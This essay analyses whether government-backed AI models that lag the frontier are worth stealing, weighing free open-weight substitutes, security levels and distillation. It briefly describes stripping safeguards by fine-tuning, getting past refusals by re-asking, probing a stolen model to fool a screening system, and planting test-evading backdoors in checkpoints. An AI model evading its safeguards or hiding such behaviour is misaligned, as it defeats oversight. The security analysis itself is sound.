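# Are National AI Models That Trail the Frontier Worth Stealing?

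## National AI models and what it means to steal one

A national AI model, also called a sovereign model, is one that a government builds, funds or formally backs so that its country depends less on foreign suppliers. Examples include Switzerland's Apertus and South Korea's A.X K1. Most trail the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. Stealing such a model means copying the file that holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It isn't obvious why anyone would steal one, since many of these files are free to download, as are many better models.

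### Weights and the versions of a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that during training the model makes predictions about a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. By the end of training, the weights contain what the model has learned. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

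Developers usually end up with more than one version of a model's weights. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer a user. During pre-training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. They then train the base model further on a smaller, selected set of data to produce a fine-tune. One fine-tune might follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, while another might read X-rays. The public usually gets a fine-tune of the first kind. The developer adds other software around it, such as filters that block harmful questions and answers, but this software is not part of the weights.

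*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips. The developers then made an "Instruct" fine-tune of each and published all four models, along with the intermediate checkpoints and training code. A thief who broke into the Swiss supercomputing centre where the models were trained would therefore find very little that is not already public. Other developers publish only the final fine-tune, or nothing, so a theft from them can yield a file that nobody outside has seen.

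### What a thief needs besides the file

A weights file cannot run by itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, by the American research organisation RAND, names only two other requirements. One is computing power, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model of the time. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together, which a thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

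A.X K1, for example, has 519 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of four Nvidia H200 chips, half the number in an ordinary server. Its developers pre-trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 of those chips for about 73 days. A thief avoids both the pre-training and the failed experiments that came before it.

RAND's two requirements leave out some of the work. A thief also has to load the weights into serving software, the program that takes in requests and returns answers. Good serving software is free, but it has to match the model. Apertus, for instance, uses an unusual mathematical function inside its layers, which a thief without the published code would have to identify. A competent engineer could probably do this. Serving millions of people is much harder because it takes many chips, but a spy agency or criminal group doesn't need to.

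### Which models count as national

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a public register of government-backed AI projects, and its entry rules make a workable definition. To get into CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) a project has to meet three conditions:

- Material government support. There must be a document, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and also a contribution, such as money, a stake from a sovereign wealth fund or time on a public supercomputer. A minister's kind words in a press release don't count.
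- Sovereign intent. The project must explicitly treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, whether for national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
- Substantive work. For a model this means training one from scratch or adapting an existing one, with at least $250,000 of public money where the budget is public. CNAS set the floor low on purpose, so as not to mistake a poor country's budget for a lack of ambition.

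Private projects without state backing do not count as national, even if their marketing is patriotic. A project with foreign suppliers can count if a ministry, wealth fund, public research agency or state-owned company is a party to the deal or pays for it, and if the project creates a local capability.

Two of the exclusions matter for the question of theft. The CNAS index leaves out the United States and China, whose companies have built nearly all of the top-ranked models, so a national model in this sense trails the frontier almost by definition. It also leaves out contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, even if the supplier fine-tunes the product for a ministry, unless they add to the country's own AI capability. That exclusion makes sense for an index of national capability, but a commercial model fine-tuned on a ministry's files could hold the same secrets as a home-grown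 one, so a spy would have targets beyond those in the index.

Both public institutions and private companies build national models. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, all public, made Apertus. In South Korea, the science ministry funds the programme through two agencies, but SK Telecom, a private company, bought the chips and leads the consortium that built A.X K1. Elsewhere the sponsor may be a state-owned company or a sovereign wealth fund, and some European countries work together. Apertus and A.X K1 were both built from scratch, which is less common. Most countries with a model project take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and fine-tune it on local data at a fraction of the cost, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. They usually choose Llama, from the American company Meta. A thief can get the base model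 of such a project for free, so only the fine-tuning is left to steal.

### What a thief may want

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* is a good starting point. It gives a short, quickly written list of motives for stealing frontier models, and several of these motives change when the target is a national model.

The most obvious reason to steal a model is to run it. Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased frontier model, especially one that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to catch up. A model that trails the frontier doesn't offer that advantage, though it might still be unusually good at a particular language or trade.

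Some thieves would want the model without its safeguards. Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't copy the filters around it, and further fine-tuning can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses. But anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall one after its release. The strength of this motive therefore depends on how far the stolen model's dangerous abilities exceed those of models that are already free.

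A thief who has a model's weights may also be able to recover some of the texts it was trained on. Models can reproduce parts of their training data, which researchers call memorisation, and the thief can try to extract them as often as they like without being monitored. Banerjee raises this point only for trade secrets, where a thief might learn OpenAI's methods by questioning a model if the company had trained it on internal documents. With a government model, the texts could be tax records or intelligence reports. Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed their training method to limit memorisation even though all their data were openly available.

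A thief might also hope to learn from the weights how the developer made the model. Banerjee doubts that weights reveal much beyond the architecture, and adds that anyone with enough access to steal them has probably taken the developer's other secrets too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on the theft of know-how, grants that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but treats know-how as a separate asset, spread across code, documents and people's heads. A thief can use stolen weights without further research, while know-how improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

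Banerjee's list leaves out studying how the owner's systems will behave, perhaps because outsiders can already probe a company's public chatbot. Suppose a border agency uses a private model to sort visa applications. A rival with a copy could secretly test thousands of applications on it, find wording that gets a bad one through, and then use that wording in a real application. The copy's value for this purpose depends on who relies on the model and for what, not on how the model ranks against the frontier.

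Lastly, a thief may want to sell the model or publish it. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, then doubts the figure, on the ground that weights are worth little "on the margin" if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish a stolen model on principle. A state probably would not, because exposure would be diplomatically costly and the owner could prove the theft, for example by training in a secret passphrase that sets off a telltale response. (Banerjee also considers a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. That is a problem of control more than of theft, and it concerns far more capable systems than most national models.)

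### Attackers and security levels

How hard a model is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
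| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels describe what protection an organisation would need against a given attacker, but not whether a particular model deserves that protection. RAND judged in 2024 that the highest level, SL5, was not yet achievable. Nevo, the lead author of that assessment, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

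The descriptions of the least capable attackers are out of date. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI now replaces some of the people. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave participants no statistically significant help on hacking tasks. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A hobbyist with $1,000 is probably a more serious attacker today than the table suggests, which puts a small public institute with SL1 protection at greater risk.

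### The marginal value of a stolen model

All of this comes together in a subtraction. Take a thief with a task in mind. The marginal value of a stolen model is

*worth of the stolen model for the task − worth of the best downloadable substitute for the same task − cost and risk of the theft*

where the best downloadable substitute is the most capable open-weight model that the thief could use without stealing anything. If the result is negative, a sensible thief stays at home. Whether national models are worth stealing turns on the terms of this subtraction, and people who disagree about the answer mostly disagree about the size of one of them.

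With a published model such as Apertus, the first two terms cancel because the best substitute is at least as good as the model itself, leaving only the cost. RAND makes the same point about defense, saying that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For a private fine-tune of Llama, the difference between the first two terms is at most what the fine-tuning added, which could be slightly better grammar in a minor language or the contents of an archive.

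Each new open-weight release makes the free substitute more valuable, while the stolen model stays the same. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This is a strong reason to doubt that trailing models attract thieves who want to run, misuse or sell them, but it doesn't apply to the other motives. However capable a free model is, it wasn't trained on the ministry's files and doesn't make the same mistakes as the border agency's model, so it has almost no value as a substitute for those purposes.

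RAND's budgets give a rough upper bound on the cost of a theft. A crime syndicate that spends $1 million on an operation needs the gap between the first two terms to be worth more than that. The cost to a state is harder to estimate. RAND points out that states build their hacking tools once and use them many times, so one more theft costs them far less than the full budget suggests. Discovery could also do diplomatic damage, and a first attempt could lead the owner to tighten security and foil a second. Still, a poorly guarded model costs little to steal. Even one far behind the frontier is worth stealing if its advantage over the free alternative, on some task the thief cares about, outweighs the cost and risk of taking it.

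## The case that most national models are not worth stealing

For most national models, the marginal value of theft is negative even before counting the cost of the break-in. The thief can usually download the same file, and when the file is private, a better model is nearly always available for free. A thief who wants something better than any free model would do better to target the American frontier companies than a government's model.

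### Most are already public

In Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez, one of the researchers behind the CNAS index, sorted the index's 50 language-model projects by whether and how their developers had published the weights as of January 2026. Twenty-six had published them under permissive licences, and another 11 had published them with conditions, such as crediting the developer or not using the model commercially. Six had promised to publish them but hadn't yet. Only three were clearly closed, and the public record was unclear for the remaining four.

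Chavez counts the promised models as open and gets 43 of 50, or 86 percent. That is too high for a question about theft, because a promised model stays private until its release. Excluding the six promised models gives 37 of 50, or 74 percent. The 11 models with conditional licences belong in that total, because a clause against commercial use won't stop someone who is willing to steal a model.

The count is almost a year old but is probably still about right. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published in August, lists 41 new projects from the first half of the year, for a total of 184 in 67 countries. But 80 percent of the new projects were infrastructure, such as data centres, and 5 percent were datasets, so at most about six were models. Even if all six were closed, two-thirds of national models would still be free to download.

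### Most are weaker than what is free

Forty of the 50 projects disclosed how they built their model. Nineteen adapted an existing open-weight model, 17 trained one from scratch, and four did both. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 base models that Chavez could identify, followed by France's Mistral with seven, Google's Gemma with six and Alibaba's Qwen with five.

A fine-tuned model gets most of its general ability from its base model, so it becomes outdated as its base does. The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a flagship reasoning model, in September 2025. Its developers had built it on Qwen 2.5, which was then a year old, and Alibaba had released the next generation of Qwen that spring. This delay is hard to avoid because new free models keep coming out while a ministry chooses a base, collects local data, trains, tests and arranges a launch.

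Models trained from scratch don't depend on an old base, and they are becoming more common. CNAS found that their number has roughly doubled every year and that they make up about 40 percent of all model projects. It also found that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

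However, a model's size is weaker evidence of its ability than it looks. The testing company Artificial Analysis averages models' results on a set of benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) pointed out that in August 2026 Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights, scored 52 on that index, one point below GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with more than 700 billion. A small national model could in principle be just as good. Most national models probably trail because their developers lack money, data and experience, and only test results can show how far behind they are.

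### How far free models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the quality of free models by how many months they trail closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. They estimate how long ago the best closed models were at the level of the current best open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average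 lag was four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 5 percent rule favours open models. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had widened slightly.

Others have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same Intelligence Index score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, as did Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models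 on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) also covers hacking, using a version of Epoch AI's index that Epoch built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Source | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
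| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. These figures measure how long after the first closed model the first open model reached the same score, checked at intervals of usually five percentage points on each benchmark. Developers of open models may train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, which would raise their scores on those tests. Part of the difference could also come from how the private tests are run.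 Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the developer, and those companies sometimes run open models badly.

Whether the best free models trail the frontier by three months or ten matters much less to someone thinking of stealing a national model than to someone thinking of stealing a frontier one. Even if the lag is ten months, the highest estimate, a private national model would have to be within ten months of the frontier to beat the best free model at general tasks. Few national programmes are anywhere near that, though some are aiming for it.

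Free models are also good enough in absolute terms for much of what a thief might want to do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research on the subject, includes an example more relevant to criminals. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

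A criminal may not have to remove a free model's safeguards. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. Both models are also cheap to run. One long attempt to break into AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

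### Distillation as another route to frontier ability

Some states and companies want frontier ability, and they can get part of it through distillation, without breaking into anyone's servers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of the weaker model sends a stronger one a huge number of questions, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights.

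Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 a day.

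On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that campaigns to extract output from rival models "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The firms allegedly hid the traffic using fake accounts, cloud resellers that strip out identifying details, and a grey market of relay services, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

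The agencies were more cautious about who was behind the campaigns. They wrote that these took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six firms responded to requests for comment.

If the agencies are roughly right, the campaigns weaken the case for stealing a national model. A developer with chips and engineers can get closer to the frontier by questioning Claude than by stealing a model well behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI also publish weights, including those of the strongest free Chinese models, so some of what they extract probably ends up in files that a small country or a criminal group can download without opening any fake accounts.

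Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign firms can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation. American companies are also trying to make distillation harder, and the three agencies suggest that the companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. So a state that wants a frontier model's full capabilities still has a reason to steal weights, but it would steal them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

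### A worked example: Sarvam 105B

India's Sarvam 105B is one of the more ambitious national models. Sarvam AI trained it from scratch in India, on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission, and published it with a smaller model in early 2026. Sarvam 105B scores 18 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2, 2026).

The obvious comparison is with Z.AI's GLM-5, which took the lead among open-weight models in February with a score of 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). Its score was still 50 in early April in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so the two results are comparable.

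Suppose, contrary to fact, that Sarvam had kept its weights private. Let *v(s)* be what a model with score *s* is worth to a particular thief for general use, and let *C* be the cost and risk of the theft. Then

*marginal value = v(18) − v(50) − C*

Nobody knows *v* in dollars, but the sign of the result doesn't depend on it. As long as a higher score is worth at least as much as a lower one, *v(18) − v(50)* can't be positive, and *C* only lowers the result. The thief would gain nothing even if Sarvam had no security.

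A thief without the hardware to run GLM-5 can still find free models of Sarvam 105B's size that outperform it. GLM-5's weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, while Sarvam 105B's would need roughly 210 gigabytes at the same precision. Artificial Analysis compared Sarvam 105B with four free models of similar size, which scored between 22 and 33, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at the top. Sarvam 105B also scored lower than GLM-4.7-Flash, a much smaller free model that scored 30 with about 30 billion weights.

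Sarvam 105B does relatively well at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job in several steps, but it is still far behind GLM-5. It scores 25 on these tasks, ahead of two of the four models of its size, while GLM-5 scores 63.

In reality Sarvam published the weights under a permissive licence, so, as with Apertus, the marginal value of stealing them is *−C*. Reselling access wouldn't help either. Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money by serving even a stolen frontier model to the public, because they lack the chips and scale to match the owner's price, which in Sarvam's case was zero in April 2026.

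This comparison works for other models only if both scores come from the same version of the index. In an August listing, Artificial Analysis estimated GLM-5's score at 28, although the model hadn't changed. Comparing that figure with Sarvam's 18 from April would give a gap of 10 points, when the real gap was 32. The date of the comparison also matters. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports a gain of 11 points over GLM-5.1, a model of the same size that had come out only in April. A thief who took a national model in the spring would have had to compare it with a much better free one by June.

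### Strength in local languages and law

General indexes could understate what national models can do. The Intelligence Index tests models in English, while governments often pay for their own models because foreign ones handle their languages badly. A model that scores 18 might still be the best in the world at reading handwritten land deeds in Odia.

There is some evidence for this kind of advantage, but not much. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the result beat Meta's Llama 4 Scout. That is a success for a model well below the frontier, but Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, is a weak point of comparison. In the data that Epoch AI published with its May estimate, it scores 131, while Kimi K2.6, a free model from April 2026, scores 152. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best open and closed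 models. The test may well have been enough for the canton's purposes, but a thief would want to know how the fine-tuned model compares with the best free model available at the time.

The other example is Indian. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an enthusiastic article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), says Sarvam's document-reading and speech models beat Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on benchmarks for Indian languages. Gemini and ChatGPT are stronger rivals than Llama Scout, at least in general ability. A specialised model could plausibly win at such tasks, since large companies have less reason to collect recordings of Odia speech. But the wins are in reading scanned pages and producing speech, so they don't show that Sarvam 105B itself has an edge in Indian languages.

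Even a large local advantage is worth stealing only if it is secret, and most are not. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its ability in Romansh or Tamil. The 37 projects whose weights were already public in January are free substitutes, so a thief who needs a model for one of their languages can start with those.

Knowledge of a country's legal system is harder still to monopolise. Statutes and most court rulings are public, and a capable model doesn't need to have been trained on them. GLM-5 can take in 200,000 tokens at a time, enough for a long code of law, and answer questions about it. A national model might be better at describing how officials apply the rules in practice, particularly if its developers trained it on internal files, but a thief would then be after the files more than the legal skill.

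Models for dialects and small languages are better candidates for theft, because the training data can be scarce. A spy agency might want to transcribe thousands of intercepted phone calls in a regional language. It can't upload them to the national developer's public service without revealing what it has intercepted, so it needs a model it can run privately. The free alternative might be Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, which several national projects have used as a base. If the national model's weights are unreleased and it makes half as many mistakes as Whisper, stealing it could be worthwhile, however badly the developer's chatbot scores on a general index.

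But that agency might do better to steal the recordings and transcripts used to train the model. It could use them to fine-tune the best freely available speech model, and do so again when a better one came out. If the developer offers a public transcription service, the agency could also distil the model by submitting harmless radio recordings and training its own model on the transcripts. Stealing the weights makes most sense when the data are out of reach and there is no public service to query.

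### The closed minority

The figures so far describe the typical national model, and a thief has no reason to pick a typical one. In January 2026 the index included three clearly closed projects: SoberanIA in Brazil, which was closed at launch, Moein in Oman, and a pilot by the Vietnamese company Viettel. With the four unclear projects and the six unfulfilled promises added, as many as 13 of the 50 models had weights that an outsider couldn't download. The value of any of these 13 can't be judged from the fact that the other 37 are free.

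The three closed models are also unlikely to be a random sample, because governments have less reason to publish a model that does sensitive work. The little that is public about them fits this. Oman built Moein for internal government use, and Viettel's pilot is for public administration. A model that a government keeps private is therefore more likely than average to contain something that a free model lacks. There are probably more than three closed models, because a public register can't include a project that a government has kept secret.

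National projects may also be shifting toward models for particular industries. CNAS notes that such projects first appeared in 2025 and became more common in 2026, with a shipbuilding model in South Korea and a financial one in Taiwan. It expects the strongest demand from industries with proprietary data, heavy regulation or a role in national security. Those industries would also lose the most by publishing their models' weights.

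## Versions that the developer keeps back

A developer that gives one model away may keep back a larger one, a newer one, or a copy without safeguards. A thief can take any of these, so the number of published models doesn't show whether the developer has anything worth stealing. The same subtraction applies, with the published model now counted among the free substitutes.

### Larger and newer models

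Developers most often keep a model private in order to sell it. Naver, a South Korean internet company that took part in the first round of the government's model programme, publishes small models under the name HyperCLOVA X SEED and keeps its flagship closed. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a flagship reasoning model called THINK. Naver planned to keep the full-size THINK on its own servers and publish a smaller version under a business-friendly licence. It would shrink the model by pruning, which cuts out parts of the network, and by distillation.

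THINK may not be worth stealing. On Korean tests it was competitive with other models of its size, and a version that reads images matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Those results were respectable in June 2025, but GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's best model even then, and free models have improved a great deal since. A thief might still want some skill in Korean that free models lack.

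Other large models exist mainly to train smaller ones. In SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, Hironobu Tamba, who runs its subsidiary SB Intuitions, describes a Japanese model with 460 billion weights as a "teacher". It is too slow and expensive for everyday business use, so the company distils it into "students" that customers can afford. SoftBank (2025) reports that one student, the 70-billion-weight Sarashina mini, went on sale to companies through an online service in November 2025. Tamba plans to combine several 70-billion-weight specialist models into the next teacher, as a step towards a model with a trillion weights.

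SB Intuitions may already have published an earlier version of the teacher, which otherwise looks like a good example of a valuable file that outsiders can't get. SB Intuitions (2024) announced the release of a Japanese model with about 400 billion weights, though the download page, SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2-8x70B*, lists over 450 billion. The published model's size and date are close to the teacher's, but it is unclear whether they are the same model. If they are, a thief would gain only the training that SB Intuitions added after publication. Otherwise, the thief would gain a private model that has a similar published relative and would compete with every stronger free model. Tamba admits that the first feedback on Sarashina mini from SoftBank staff, who were used to ChatGPT and Gemini, was "tough".

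SB Intuitions is also a borderline case of a national developer. NICT (2026), Japan's public institute for communications technology, announced joint research with the company on language model safety, and is contributing language data and expertise. This is material support from the state, but supporting safety research is less than paying for the model.

Some models are private only temporarily. These include any model still in training and those from the six national projects that had promised their weights by January 2026 but not released them. A developer may also hold back a finished model while it runs safety checks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed,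 and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its evaluations.

The big open-weight companies have kept back much stronger models than any of these. Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 as the teacher of its smaller Llama 4 models but never published it. It has also kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Consensus Drift quotes Meta's AI chief as saying, after a safety review, that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that Alibaba closed its flagship Max models in late 2025 while still publishing smaller ones, then promised in July 2026 to publish the next Max. Private models like these can be better than any free one because their owners are close to the frontier, whereas a national developer can keep back just as many models without having one that good.

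### How the value runs out

A private checkpoint is worth stealing only while it is better than what anyone can download. That period ends when the developer publishes it or when someone else publishes something better. Suppose the thief has the model running *d* days after the theft, and its advantage ends after *T* days. Let *g* be what each day's use is worth to the thief beyond a day's use of the best free model, and let *C* be the cost and risk of the theft, as before. Then, as long as *T* is greater than *d*,

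*marginal value = (T − d) × g − C*

Moonshot planned to keep back Kimi K3's weights for only a short time. Ferrari reports that it launched the model on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. Until then, the best open-weight model that anyone could download was GLM-5.2. Suppose a criminal group stole K3 on launch day and got it running in three days, which is optimistic because a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed. The group would have eight days to use K3 before the weights were due to be free. If K3 was worth $50,000 a day more to the group than GLM-5.2 (an invented and generous figure), the theft would bring in 8 × $50,000, or $400,000. RAND's budget for a crime syndicate's operation runs up to $1 million.

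A group that broke in a month before launch would have had more time with the model, though it might have found only an unfinished checkpoint. Some of what a thief does with a model also stays valuable after the model is public. A software flaw that K3 found on July 20 can still be exploited on July 28 if nobody has fixed it. For an attacker with a list of targets ready, *g* could be far more than $50,000 a day, and a short lead over free models might pay for the whole operation.

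When a competitor publishes a model, the effect is the same as when the owner does. A private national model that was five points ahead of GLM-5.1 on the Intelligence Index in April 2026 would have been six points behind GLM-5.2 in June, whether or not its owner had published it.

Most national models have no lead to protect. If Sarvam 105B had been kept private, its *g* for general use would have been zero or less from the day it finished training. A larger model in the same family would have to close a 32-point gap before it mattered how long the developer kept it private.

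### Whether the American argument carries over

People who worry about the theft of unreleased models usually have American companies in mind. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, explains the concern. Experts at the time put China 7 to 10 months behind the United States. American companies were internally testing models more advanced than anything public, so stealing one could wipe out much of that lead in a single operation. China could use the model for hacking or weapons, or to speed up its own AI research. It could also get around American limits on chip exports by distilling the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones.

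Every step of the argument depends on the stolen model being better than what the thief already has. Distillation gives even a thief with few chips a use for a very large model, but the thief wants the best available teacher. If a free model is stronger than the national lab's private one, the thief can distil the free model instead, legally in most cases and without a break-in. The thief would also do better to use the free model for research assistance and hacking. The argument therefore gives a government no reason to guard an unreleased model that is behind the free ones, even if the model is large, expensive and secret.

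A rival state might want to steal an unreleased model for intelligence, whatever the model's quality. The theft could show whether Japan's next model works, for example, or whether a ministry has exaggerated its progress. But a spy can learn that from internal test results, which are easier to copy than hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

The article's warning about sabotage applies better here. According to the article, researchers have built models that behave well in tests and misbehave later, and an intruder could plant such behaviour in a model meant for infrastructure or defence. The damage would depend on who relies on the model, and a government may rely heavily on a mediocre one. An unreleased checkpoint is a convenient place to plant it because every later version inherits whatever is in the checkpoint. Since a saboteur has to change the file and not just read it as a thief would,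 a developer of a weak model has more reason to control who can alter its checkpoints than to keep them secret.

### Training code and notes

The servers that hold checkpoints usually also hold training code, test results and records of what went wrong. RAND's work on algorithmic insights, its term for methods that make AI systems better or cheaper, helps in judging how much this material adds to the value of a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with limited chips would clearly want such methods.

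Two of the properties they use to describe an insight affect its value to a thief. One is transferability, or how easily a method works on other models and tasks. The other is shelf life, or how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or others find it independently. Their example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, the technique that made chatbots much more usable. A thief who learned it before its inventors published it could have used it on any language model.

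A lab that trails the frontier is less likely to have such a secret, but it could, because a developer with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power or less. (They add that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and that outside analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.) A model's score alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the methods used to build it.

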